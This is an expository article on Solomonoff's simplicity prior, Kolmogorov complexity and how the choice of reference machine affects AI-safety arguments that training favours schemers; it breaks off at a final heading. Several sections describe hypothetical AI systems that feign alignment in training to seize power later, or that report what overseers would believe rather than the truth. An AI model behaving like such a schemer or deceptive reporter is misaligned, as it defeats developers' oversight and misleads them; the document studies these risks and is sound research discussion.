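# Simplicity priors and the choice of reference machine in arguments about what AI training produces

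## What is a simplicity prior, and why is it used to predict how AI systems turn out?

A simplicity prior is a rule that gives simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones before any evidence comes in. The idea comes from Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. Since the 1960s it has also had a mathematical form, which measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. AI safety researchers have used this mathematics to predict what sort of system a training process will produce when several sorts would do equally well in training. Some of them conclude that training favours systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals. However, program length depends on the programming language, so forecasts based on it may depend on the language too.

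### Many functions fit the same data

A machine learning procedure takes inputs paired with their correct outputs, finds a function that reproduces those outputs, and applies that function to new inputs. The examples alone never determine which function to choose. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with an example small enough that the possible functions can be counted.

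Take the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, so that counting past 18 wraps round to 0. An unknown function f assigns one of these numbers to each of them, and three of its values are known: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? Most people will guess that the function is f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

passes through the same three points, because the product vanishes at each of them. At 0 it gives −352, which is 9 modulo 19. There are many more candidates. Sixteen inputs remain unobserved and each could go to any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give any particular answer at 0. A learner that treated all the fitting functions as equally likely would have learned nothing about f(0). Every answer would still have a probability of one in nineteen.

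Learning theory usually advises searching a small family of functions, since it is easy to find a good fit in a large one. The family of 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less is too large here, because nineteen of them pass through the three points and each gives a different answer at 0. The family of straight lines a₁x + a₀ has only 361 members, including f₁, but so does the family of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which includes f₂. The second family seems contrived, but its size doesn't show what is wrong with it. A general preference for low-degree polynomials doesn't solve the problem either, because it fails badly on the function that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, which anyone would call simple.

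When two solutions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must make a learner prefer one of them, and this is called its *inductive bias*. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether this bias could itself come from experience, as human instincts came from evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function, and each day it faces a single input and dies if its output differs from that of a target function, f₁. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three. But if the population began as an even spread over all possible functions, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input, because selection removed the creatures that failed and left the rest in their original proportions. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the general point that every learning algorithm carries restrictive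 assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

### Measuring simplicity by program length

To turn "prefer the simple function" into a definite rule, one needs a way to measure simplicity. The standard construction starts from Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, each of which follows its own finite table of instructions. Mathematicians can put all of them in a numbered list, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A *universal* Turing machine U can do the work of every machine on the list, provided that its input begins with the right number:

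U(⟨i⟩p) = Tᵢ(p)

Here ⟨i⟩ is a string of bits that encodes the number i, and p is the input Tᵢ would have received. The string ⟨i⟩ works as an interpreter, like software that lets one kind of computer run programs written for another. Real programming languages also correspond to universal machines. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that a computer's native assembly language amounts to one particular universal machine. There are infinitely many others, and the one used to measure program length is the *reference machine*.

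The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on the reference machine:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrate it with a string of ten thousand ones. A one-line program prints it, "for i := 1 to 10000; print 1", and the only part of that program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes 14 binary digits. The digits of π look patternless and have a short program all the same. Ten thousand tosses of a coin almost never do. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, simply because there are too few short programs to go round. K has one awkward property: no algorithm can compute it for every string. In practice people make do with the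 output size of a compression program such as gzip.

Ray Solomonoff, who arrived at program length as a measure of complexity independently of Andrei Kolmogorov, used it to define a prior. Imagine that the reference machine reads its program from a series of fair coin tosses. A given program of ten bits then comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, and each further bit halves the chance. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the probability that the machine, fed in this way, prints something that begins with x:

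M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over the programs p that make U print an output beginning with x, excluding any program that extends another in the sum. Suppose a 100-bit program on some machine prints the ten thousand ones. That program alone gives the string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whereas tossing a coin for each digit would produce it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. To predict the next digit, we compare M for the two possible continuations. After a long enough run of ones, the prior makes another one nearly certain.

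The same reasoning favors f₁ over f₂. On a machine with ordinary arithmetic, a program for f₁ only has to return its input, while a program for f₂ must also store three constants and multiply. If that takes twenty extra bits, f₂ starts with about a millionth of the weight of f₁. Both functions fit the three observations equally well, so the observations don't change that ratio. The *simplicity gap* between two solutions is the difference in their description lengths on a stated reference machine, which is twenty bits in this example.

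Ebtekar and colleagues argue that shorter programs deserve more weight because somebody could hit upon them by typing at random, so a bias towards them favours methods that can be found. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory supports Occam's razor as well as its admirers suppose. The Solomonoff prior's predictions converge on the truth for every pattern that a computer could generate, but the proof needs only that the prior gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class. One can build the same family of priors from a biased source of random bits, and then high probability no longer goes with short programs in any straightforward way. This weakens the case for simplicity as a norm of good reasoning, but it matters less for forecasts about AI, which rely on the factual claim that training lands on simple solutions.

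### Models that look alike in training

A neural network computes a function that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error or raise its reward. Here too, more than one result can fit the data. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a network that learns to sort images into two classes. Every image in one class shows a blue shape of one outline, and every image in the other shows a red shape of another outline, so sorting by colour and sorting by outline both score perfectly. When the experimenter swaps the colours, the results show that the network has learned to sort by colour, and according to Hubinger this happens every time.

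In that case anyone can find out which rule the network learned by swapping the colours. The safety arguments concern differences that are much harder to detect. A *schemer* is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later for goals of its own. An *aligned model* here means one that pursues the goal its trainers specified, for its own sake. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an aligned model of this kind a "training saint" and gives the example of a system rewarded for collecting gold coins. Both models would collect coins during training. The aligned model would do so because it values them, while a schemer might value paperclips over the long run and collect coins because it would be corrected if it stopped. A schemer also has a reason to behave well on any test it recognises as one, so testing in new situations may not distinguish the two.

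*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar pair in work on honesty. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to do this well it has to track what is happening in the room, including things the camera misses. The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand well enough to know the right answer. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which answers from the first part's information about the room, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a human evaluator would believe after seeing the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers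 that it is still there.

The two reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, give identical answers on the training scenes, and Christiano and colleagues consider it an open question which one gradient descent would find. But they add that whenever the people labeling the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator does not, so the simulator fits the labels better. Inductive bias alone decides between the two only if the labels contain no errors.

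### The common form of the arguments

Most arguments that use simplicity to predict what training produces have the same form. Training favours simple solutions among those that fit the training data; solutions of a certain kind are simpler than their rivals; so training favours that kind. In Hubinger's version, the simpler kind is the schemer. An aligned model has to contain a specification of everything its trainers want, which may be very intricate, while a schemer needs only a long-term goal, which can be very simple, and can work out the rest from its knowledge of the world. Hubinger offers this as a partial analysis. He says that the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood, and he thinks that schemers do worse on speed, another likely component of those biases, because they have extra reasoning to do.

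Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) still use this form of argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They argue that quite different motivations can earn the maximum reward under the same training, so what they call implicit priors help determine which one appears. These priors include simplicity, speed and the habits left over from earlier training. Their simplicity argument compares schemers with "fitness-seekers", models that aim at reward or at whatever else gives them influence once deployed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) attributes "a kind of simplicity" to both types, because a single goal covers every context, whereas a patchwork model has separate motives for separate situations. Simplicity in this sense gives no reason to expect a schemer over a fitness-seeker. It also differs somewhat from Hubinger's sense, which concerns the length of the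 code needed to write the algorithm down.

A reference machine enters these arguments in two places, one of which is the measure of simplicity. As Carlsmith explains Hubinger's notion, the length of a network's algorithm is the length it would have if rewritten in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this *rewriting simplicity*, and the result depends on the language chosen. A theorem limits the difference in length between any two languages to a constant, but Carlsmith is unsure whether that constant can be ignored when comparing a schemer with an aligned model.

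The argument also claims that training follows the measure. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of one particular network rather than running programs on a universal machine, so any bias it produces is specific to that network and procedure. Machine learning researchers broadly agree that neural networks favour functions that are simple in some sense, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) calls the tendency "well-documented". But the argument needs the stronger claim that training favours programs that are short on the same machine that ranked the schemer as simpler. The reason Carlsmith finds most persuasive for expecting any simplicity bias is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for earning reward. This is a reason to expect what he calls *parameter simplicity*, and it supports a forecast based on program length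 only to the extent that the two measures agree.

If "simple" is defined as whatever training favours, the claim that training favours simple solutions is true automatically. Such a definition is always possible because, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which likelier objects have shorter descriptions. But nobody can then show that schemers are simple without first showing that training favours them, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Carlsmith calls this usage "trivial simplicity" and warns against it. To avoid it, anyone making the argument has to choose a reference machine on independent grounds and then produce evidence that training favours short programs on that machine.

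## How far can the choice of language change which of two things is simpler?

For any object, the lengths of the shortest programs in two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This result, the *invariance theorem*, is the usual reply to the worry that simplicity depends on language. Carlsmith's doubt is about the size of that fixed number. A few hundred bits hardly matter when describing one very large object, but they can matter a great deal when comparing two, because the difference between two long descriptions may itself be only a few hundred bits.

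### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can do the work of any machine, some fixed string of bits turns it into V: when U reads that string followed by a program p, it outputs whatever V would output on p alone. The length of the shortest such string is the *translation constant* c(V→U), the cost in bits of running V's programs on U. The theorem holds for every object x:

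K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(V→U)

To prove it, take the shortest program for x on V, which is K_V(x) bits long, and put the interpreter string in front of it. The resulting program makes U print x and is K_V(x) + c(V→U) bits long, so the shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than that. Swapping the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c(U→V), so the two complexities never differ by more than the larger of the two constants.

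Neither constant depends on x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate this with two ordinary languages, LISP and Java. A single Java-to-LISP compiler works for every Java program, however long. On this basis, Grünwald and Vitányi describe an object's complexity as an intrinsic property of the object, independent of the language used to describe it.

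The proof requires a universal machine that, given the right prefix, behaves exactly like any other machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) separates three meanings of "universal", and the weakest, that the machine can print every string, is not enough for the proof. Suppose a machine works like U except that every bit of the program has to be typed twice. It can print anything U can, but every program is twice as long, so the difference in length grows with the length of the program on U, and no constant limits it.

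Each extra bit of program length halves an object's weight in the Solomonoff prior. An additive constant in program length therefore becomes a multiplicative constant in probability, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes. If the translation constants between two machines are 100 bits, the prior probabilities they assign to the same string can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

### What happens to a comparison

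Suppose that A is simpler than B on U, so that the simplicity gap K_U(B) − K_U(A) is positive. How much of the gap is sure to remain on V? In the worst case the change of machine lengthens A's description as much as the theorem allows and shortens B's as much as it allows:

K_V(A) ≤ K_U(A) + c(U→V)

K_V(B) ≥ K_U(B) − c(V→U)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

K_V(B) − K_V(A) ≥ K_U(B) − K_U(A) − [c(U→V) + c(V→U)]

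The same argument with A and B exchanged limits how far the gap can grow. Changing the machine can therefore move the gap by at most the sum of the two translation constants. The theorem guarantees that A stays simpler only if the gap exceeds that sum, though A may well stay simpler even if the gap is smaller.

### How large the constants are

For most pairs of languages, nobody has worked out the constants. Tromp (2006) did so for two very small languages in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*. The lambda calculus is a notation in which everything is a function, including numbers and data. In Tromp's binary version, 00 begins the definition of a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of ones ending in a zero stands for a variable. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds every program from two fixed functions called S and K.

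An interpreter for combinatory logic takes 130 bits in binary lambda calculus, and an interpreter for binary lambda calculus takes 617 bits in combinatory logic. Tromp calls this the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem. The sum is 747 bits, about as much as 93 characters of plain text. An object that is simpler than its rival in one of these languages is certain to be simpler in the other only if the gap is larger than 747 bits. A gap of that size gives the simpler object a prior probability roughly 10²²⁵ times that of its rival. The gap between f₁(x) = x and its contrived competitor f₂ was only 20 bits. The true constants could be lower, since somebody may yet find shorter interpreters.

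Other languages give a sense of the range of interpreter sizes. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a universal machine for that language in 232 bits of its own code. It also includes an interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight instructions. The IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, published an interpreter for binary lambda calculus in 650 bytes of C, and Justine (2022) wrote one in 383 bytes of machine code for ordinary PC processors.

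| Interpreter for | Written in | Size in bits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 130 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | PC machine code | 3,064 | Justine |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 | IOCCC |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 | Tromp |
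| Brainfuck | Itself | 1,269 | Tromp |
| Turing machines (Roger Penrose's design) | Itself | 5,495 | Tromp |

The figure for C counts eight bits for every character of source text, so a tighter encoding would lower it. For Brainfuck, only one of the two interpreter lengths in the sum is available, because Tromp leaves the interpreter in the other direction "as an exercise for die-hard Brainfuck programmers".

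These numbers describe the worst case, and the lengths of actual descriptions often differ by much less. Tromp compares a 167-bit program in binary lambda calculus that generates the prime numbers with a 23-byte (184-bit) Haskell expression that lists them. The difference is 17 bits, although an interpreter for Haskell would be far longer.

Still, when two things are close in simplicity, which one is simpler sometimes changes between languages that nobody designed for that purpose. Tromp's 2006 paper contains an example involving fixpoint operators, which are functions that let a language without named functions express recursion. In binary lambda calculus, Haskell Curry's operator takes 25 bits and Alan Turing's takes 30. After translation into combinatory logic, Curry's takes 65 bits and Turing's takes 59. These are the lengths of two particular programs under one method of translation,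 not Kolmogorov complexities, but the order of Kolmogorov complexities can also reverse when the gap is small.

### A machine built to reverse the verdict

How bad can it get if someone chooses the machine with a result in mind? Start with any universal machine U and any object A, and define a new machine V with two rules:

V(1) = A

V(0p) = U(p)

On V, the shortest program for the object A is one bit long. For every other object, the shortest program is exactly one bit longer than on U, because it is the old program with a 0 in front. V is also universal, since after the 0 it can do whatever U can.

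Suppose A takes 1,000 bits to describe on U and B takes 600. B is then simpler on U by 400 bits and has about 2⁴⁰⁰ times the prior weight. On V, A takes one bit and B takes 601, so A is simpler by 600 bits, a total shift of 1,000 bits in A's favor.

This is consistent with the theorem. Running U's programs on V takes one extra bit, but an interpreter for V written for U must output A when it reads a 1, so it must contain a description of A. Its length, c(V→U), is therefore about K_U(A). The theorem gives the lower bound, K_U(A) ≤ K_V(A) + c(V→U). Since K_U(A) is 1,000 and K_V(A) is 1, the constant is at least 999. The upper bound comes from adding a few instructions to the shortest program for A, which read one bit and then either run that program or hand the remaining input to U. The two constants sum to slightly more than 1,000 bits, which is the most that the theorem allows the difference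 between two things' complexities to change, and switching to the rigged machine changes it by nearly that much.

The 999 bits that disappeared from A's description are now part of the machine. In general, a machine that can run U's programs with few added bits can reverse a 400-bit difference only if its own description, written for U, contains roughly 400 bits or more of information that favours the new winner. The only other way to reverse the difference is to make the loser's programs needlessly long. For example, a machine might require 400 zeros in front of any program whose output has an odd number of digits. That rule is short and contains very little information, yet it would reverse the result if B had an odd number of digits and A an even number, give or take the bits needed to break a tie. But this machine needs 400 extra bits to run some of U's programs, so c(U→V) is large even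 though the machine's own description is short.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, built rigged reference machines to test AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans its actions using a simplicity prior over all the environments it might be in. One of these machines makes the agent follow any computable policy the designer chooses, provided that the policy always keeps the expected reward above some small threshold. The agent never departs from the policy because the prior puts so much weight on environments where any departure leads to zero reward forever. With a threshold of one thousandth, the original machine's programs need only ten extra bits to run on this one. Running this machine's programs on the original requires an interpreter that includes the policy itself.

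One could rule out such machines by requiring that a candidate and some trusted machine each have a short interpreter for the other. As Leike points out, we would still have to choose the trusted machine, and whether any machine deserves that trust is a separate question.

### The order in which the choices are made

Nobody proposes to use a machine rigged to store a schemer under the program "1", but the invariance theorem doesn't settle the matter even for people who argue in good faith. Sterkenburg shows why the phrase "up to a constant" deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Its meaning depends on whether we fix the machines or the object first.

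For any two fixed machines, the difference in a sequence's complexity per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, because the constants that bound the total difference stay the same. In this sense, the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. For Tromp's two languages, the complexities of a million-bit sequence can differ by at most 617 bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

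If we fix the object first and choose the two machines afterwards, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything", in Sterkenburg's words. A machine with the rule V(1) = A shortens the description of A to a single bit, however long it was, and a machine that requires a long password before every program can make it as long as we like. Likewise, if we fix a sequence before choosing the machines, the ratio between its two prior probabilities has no limit. For two fixed machines, the prior probabilities of a million-bit sequence may differ by a factor of 2⁶¹⁷, but the average probability per symbol (the millionth root) agrees to within 0.05%.

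The safety arguments compare two particular objects of finite size, a schemer and an aligned model. These don't grow as a sequence of observations does, so dividing by length can't make the constants vanish. Someone who chooses Python before thinking about schemers can't be accused of rigging the language, and that counts for something. But an equally honest person could have chosen a different language, and the two languages might differ by hundreds or thousands of bits. Whether that difference affects the forecast depends on how many bits separate the two models, which needs a separate argument.

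### Grue

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before the mathematics existed. In 1955 Nelson Goodman defined an object as *grue* if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Goodman objected to the seemingly natural answer that we should expect the next one to be green because "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. He argued that which hypothesis is simpler depends on which words one starts with.

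Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies the objection to program length. Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and a second loop, so a simplicity prior based on Python favours another zero. But on other universal machines, which Neth calls "gruesome", the sequence that switches has the shorter program. Which sequence is simpler depends on which operations are primitive in the language.

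Suppose a machine works like U but flips every output digit after the tenth. The program that prints zeros forever on U prints ten zeros followed by ones on this machine, and the program that prints ten zeros followed by ones on U now prints zeros forever. The two hypotheses have therefore exchanged complexities exactly. A similar change works for f₁ and f₂. If a machine adds (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to the value of every function it computes, f₂ becomes as simple as f₁ was, and f₁ needs a program that subtracts the extra term.

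The rigged machine V had to store a complete description of the object it favoured, whereas the flipping machine needs only a short routine that flips the digits of the output. Flipping them twice restores the original output, so the same routine translates in both directions, and the two translation constants are equal and small. They are still large enough to change which object is simpler, because the original difference in complexity was no bigger than the length of that routine. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate therefore does little to stop the choice of machine from changing which of two hypotheses is simpler when they differ only slightly.

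Relative to the flipping machine, U is the gruesome one, because it flips every digit after the tenth. Neth concludes that, without a principled reason to prefer natural machines to gruesome ones, the Solomonoff prior gives no reason to expect another zero. He also mentions that the same worry arises earlier, when somebody decides how to write something in the world as a string of bits so that a machine can measure its complexity.

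### Every probability distribution is a preference for simplicity in some code

The freedom to choose a language is as wide as the freedom to choose a probability distribution. A *prefix code* assigns a string of bits to each object in such a way that no string is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where one ends. For four objects, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 will do. Code lengths l₁, l₂ and so on are possible for a prefix code exactly when they satisfy the Kraft inequality:

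Σ 2^(−lₙ) ≤ 1

In the example, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1, so the four terms can serve as probabilities. Every code whose sum is 1 defines a distribution in this way, giving more probability to objects with shorter strings.

Any probability distribution can also be converted into a code. An object with probability p gets a string of length log₂(1/p), rounded up. These lengths satisfy the inequality, so a code with them exists, and Grünwald and Vitányi describe a standard one, the Shannon–Fano code. Someone who believes that training produces a schemer nine times out of ten, and an aligned model otherwise, can write a code in which the schemer takes one bit and the aligned model takes four. Someone who believes the opposite can swap the two lengths, and each can correctly say that the outcome they expect is the simpler one. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that simplicity is always relative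 to a way of describing things, just as probability is relative to a distribution.

If a computer can calculate the distribution, one can also build its code into a universal machine that reads programs starting with 1 as codewords and passes programs starting with 0 to U. The rigged machine V is the extreme case, in which the distribution puts all its probability on A. To reproduce this favouritism on U, a program must again include the information stored in the machine. Grünwald and Vitányi state a theorem that, for a computable distribution f, the simplicity prior on U gives every object x at least f(x) divided by a factor of about 2 to the power K(f). A distribution that is easy to describe therefore never gives any object vastly more probability than the prior on U does. A distribution that singles out an intricate object for no simple reason can, because its description is long and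 so the factor is large.

Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the correspondence between codes and distributions is purely formal. Anyone can use a code that suits one distribution to encode outcomes that follow another. The codewords will then be longer on average than necessary, because the code that matches the true frequencies gives the shortest average length.

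## Can more data or a natural choice of machine remove the dependence?

The standard defense of the Solomonoff prior against gruesome machines is that enough data will correct for any initial choice of machine. This defense relies on Solomonoff's proof of a limit on the total error his predictor can make.

### Solomonoff's error bound

Suppose a K-bit program prints an endless sequence of zeros and ones. At each step, the Solomonoff prior on the same machine assigns a probability to the next digit, given the digits so far. The product of the probabilities it assigned to the actual digits is the prior probability of the whole run. This product never falls below 2^(−K), because the K-bit program alone contributes that much.

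This limits the number of mistakes. If we always predict the digit with the higher probability, a wrong prediction means that the right digit had a probability of at most one half, so every mistake at least halves the product. The product can't halve more than K times. We therefore make at most K mistakes, however long the sequence runs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a version that adds up the probability missing from the right answer at each step:

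Σ (1 − M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)) ≤ K ln 2

Infinitely many positive terms can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the truth. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences that involve chance, as long as a computer could calculate the true probabilities.

Changing the machine changes K by at most a translation constant. If a sequence has a 1,000-bit program on one machine, and a second machine needs a 617-bit interpreter to run it, then switching to the second machine raises the limit on mistakes from 1,000 to 1,617. Over an endless sequence, up to 617 extra mistakes hardly matter.

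The priors from different machines also converge on each other. Neth derives this from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which applies to two priors if each gives positive probability to every event the other does. The invariance theorem ensures that any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition. As both are updated on the same data, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. However, Sterkenburg points out that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge, although the priors give such sequences a probability of zero.

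### Training data cannot separate solutions that agree on it

All of this concerns the long run, and the safety arguments concern two solutions that have behaved identically so far. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the rule that governs such cases: after some data, the weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. For two solutions A and B, this means

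P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If A and B give the same output on every training input, the ratio equals one, so training doesn't change the odds between them.

The million-to-one advantage of f₁(x) = x over its contrived rival f₂ would therefore remain after a billion observations of the same three inputs. On the machine that exchanges their complexities, f₂ has the advantage, and those observations wouldn't change that either. One observation of f(0) would decide between them, but the training set doesn't contain 0.

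The same holds for a schemer whose outputs in training match those of an aligned model exactly. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because a wrong hypothesis loses weight when one of its predictions fails, and a hypothesis that goes wrong only in situations that haven't yet arisen has lost no weight. Further training removes the schemers that misbehave during it, but not those that would misbehave only in situations that training never contains.

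The argument works only if the agreement is exact. Suppose the schemer fits the data very slightly worse, so that each example multiplies its odds by 0.999. After 20,000 examples its odds have fallen by a factor of about 500 million, and about 69,000 examples would cancel a 100-bit advantage in the prior. If the extra reasoning that Hubinger attributes to schemers caused a small but steady loss of reward, enough training would outweigh any fixed prior. The same arithmetic can work against honesty, because each mistake in the human labels favours the human simulator over the direct translator.

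### A small total error can include a serious one

The bound on total error also doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Even if a system made only a thousand mistakes in a billion predictions, the bound would allow all of them to occur on the day it was deployed.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concedes that the total bound doesn't show how accurate any particular prediction is, and offers two further results. One is about a sequence that has so far been n ones. The Solomonoff prior gives a zero coming next a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because a program that prints n ones and then changes has to contain the number n. A change is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, since a million is a simpler number, though both probabilities are tiny. But which numbers count as simple depends on the machine, and on a machine with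 a short code for 982,093 the order could be reversed.

The other result limits the errors still to come after n observations. Apart from a constant, the limit is

(K(μ | x₁…xₙ) + K(n)) ln 2

where μ is the true process and K(μ | x₁…xₙ) is the length of the shortest program for it when the observations are available as input. Imagine a sequence that repeats one image, and suppose that the image takes a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After one complete copy it allows very few, because a short program can copy what has already appeared. If the future is unlike the past, however, the observations don't shorten the description and the limit stays nearly as high as it was at the start. Past data give the least protection when a system meets conditions that its training didn't cover.

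For short sequences, a suitable choice of machine can make the prior predict any continuation. Both the *Treatise* and Ebtekar and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Solomonoff's theory, accept this.

### Neth's dilemma

Even the long-run guarantee holds only for the exact Solomonoff prior, which no computer can calculate. The usual response is to approximate it, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that relying on approximations undermines the appeal to convergence.

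The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, the construction produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. The next digit is 0 if the predictor gives a 1 a probability of one half or more, and 1 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half. It therefore gives the first thousand digits a probability of at most 2^(−1000), and the whole sequence a probability of zero. The exact Solomonoff prior, by contrast, gives every such sequence some weight, because some program prints it.

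Every computable approximation therefore has a blind spot, and two approximations can have different ones. Against a predictor that treats every digit as a fair coin toss, Putnam's construction produces an endless string of zeros, and after a million of them the predictor still gives the next zero a probability of one half. A second predictor might be certain of zeros from the start. The two will never agree, however many zeros follow. A serious approximation would have much more obscure blind spots than these crude examples, but the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem fails in the same way. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to an outcome in which the same evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

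So we can keep the exact prior, which converges but which nobody can use, or use an approximation and lose the guarantee of convergence. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same computable patterns in advance, but Solomonoff's theory was supposed to rule out none. We could also treat the approximations as mere tools for reporting probabilities that are themselves incomputable, but Neth doubts that a physical system can have such probabilities. Two particular approximations may still agree, but we can't assume that they will.

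Li and Teng calculate how much error can result from approximating the ideal mixture of hypotheses. If a predictor's expected log loss is at most η bits worse than the mixture's, its extra squared error is at most η ln 2 when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weight. In a single environment of complexity K, however, the extra error can be of the order of η × 2^K. To show this, they take the ideal predictor and change it only after one very improbable opening sequence, where it makes its next N predictions by coin toss. If the opening has a probability of one in 2²⁰ and η is a hundredth of a bit, N can be about 10,000. The change barely affects the average error, but in an environment that always begins with that opening, the predictor guesses at random about 10,000 times in a row.

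The reference machine also affects these guarantees. When a predictor trains on one machine's prior and faces environments drawn from another's, Li and Teng's limit on the extra error grows with 4^c × η, where c bounds the difference in program length between the two machines. For c = 617, the larger of Tromp's two constants, 4^c is about 10³⁷¹. The actual extra error may be far below this limit, but a limit that large provides no practical assurance.

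### The search for a natural machine

If data can't correct a bad choice of machine, perhaps we can avoid choosing a bad machine in the first place. One half of the short-interpreter test requires a candidate machine to have a short interpreter on a trusted machine. Leike attributes this requirement to Hutter's 2005 book on universal AI.

Leike's rigged machine for the AIXI agent can pass the test and still make the agent perform badly. With an ordinary reward threshold, the machine fails the test only if the policy it imposes is complicated, and bad policies can be very simple. Suppose the agent earns one point for each digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third digit right and the rest wrong. If the sequence is simple, so is this policy, and the rigged machine then has short interpreters in both directions. An agent that uses this machine gets one third of the digits right,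 which is worse than tossing a coin.

More data doesn't help this agent, because it never departs from the policy and so never sees evidence that departing would be safe. An agent's choices determine what evidence it gets, whereas a pure predictor sees the correct answer whatever it predicted. Leike concludes that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

Even a stricter test would need a trusted machine to judge the others, and in 2010 Müller tried to do without one. In that scheme, as Leike describes it, one universal machine simulates another with a probability that depends on the length of the interpreter required. One can picture a random walk from machine to machine in which shorter interpreters make a step more likely. A *stationary distribution* is a set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged. If the walk settled into one, machines that are easy to simulate would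 get high probability and contrived ones would get little, without anyone having to choose a privileged machine.

No stationary distribution exists, because of a symmetry that the machine with flipped digits illustrates. If we relabel the outputs of every universal machine by the same reversible rule, any prefix that made one machine behave like another still does, so all the interpreter lengths stay the same. Gruesome machines therefore simulate each other exactly as easily as natural ones do. The lengths give no basis for favouring a machine over its relabelled copy, so a stationary distribution would have to give both the same probability. But there are infinitely many ways to relabel, and infinitely many machines can't all have the same positive probability without the total exceeding one.

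Averaging over all the machines also requires a choice, because somebody has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* gives every universal machine some weight and mixes their priors. It proves that every such mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior is such a mixture. The average is therefore no more neutral than the prior of a single machine.

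Sterkenburg allows that there may be a good independent argument that one machine is the most natural. But Solomonoff's theory can't provide that argument, because its guarantees apply equally to all universal machines. An argument for a particular machine would look much like an argument for a particular inductive bias, which the theory was meant to make unnecessary.

### Measuring length from what is already available

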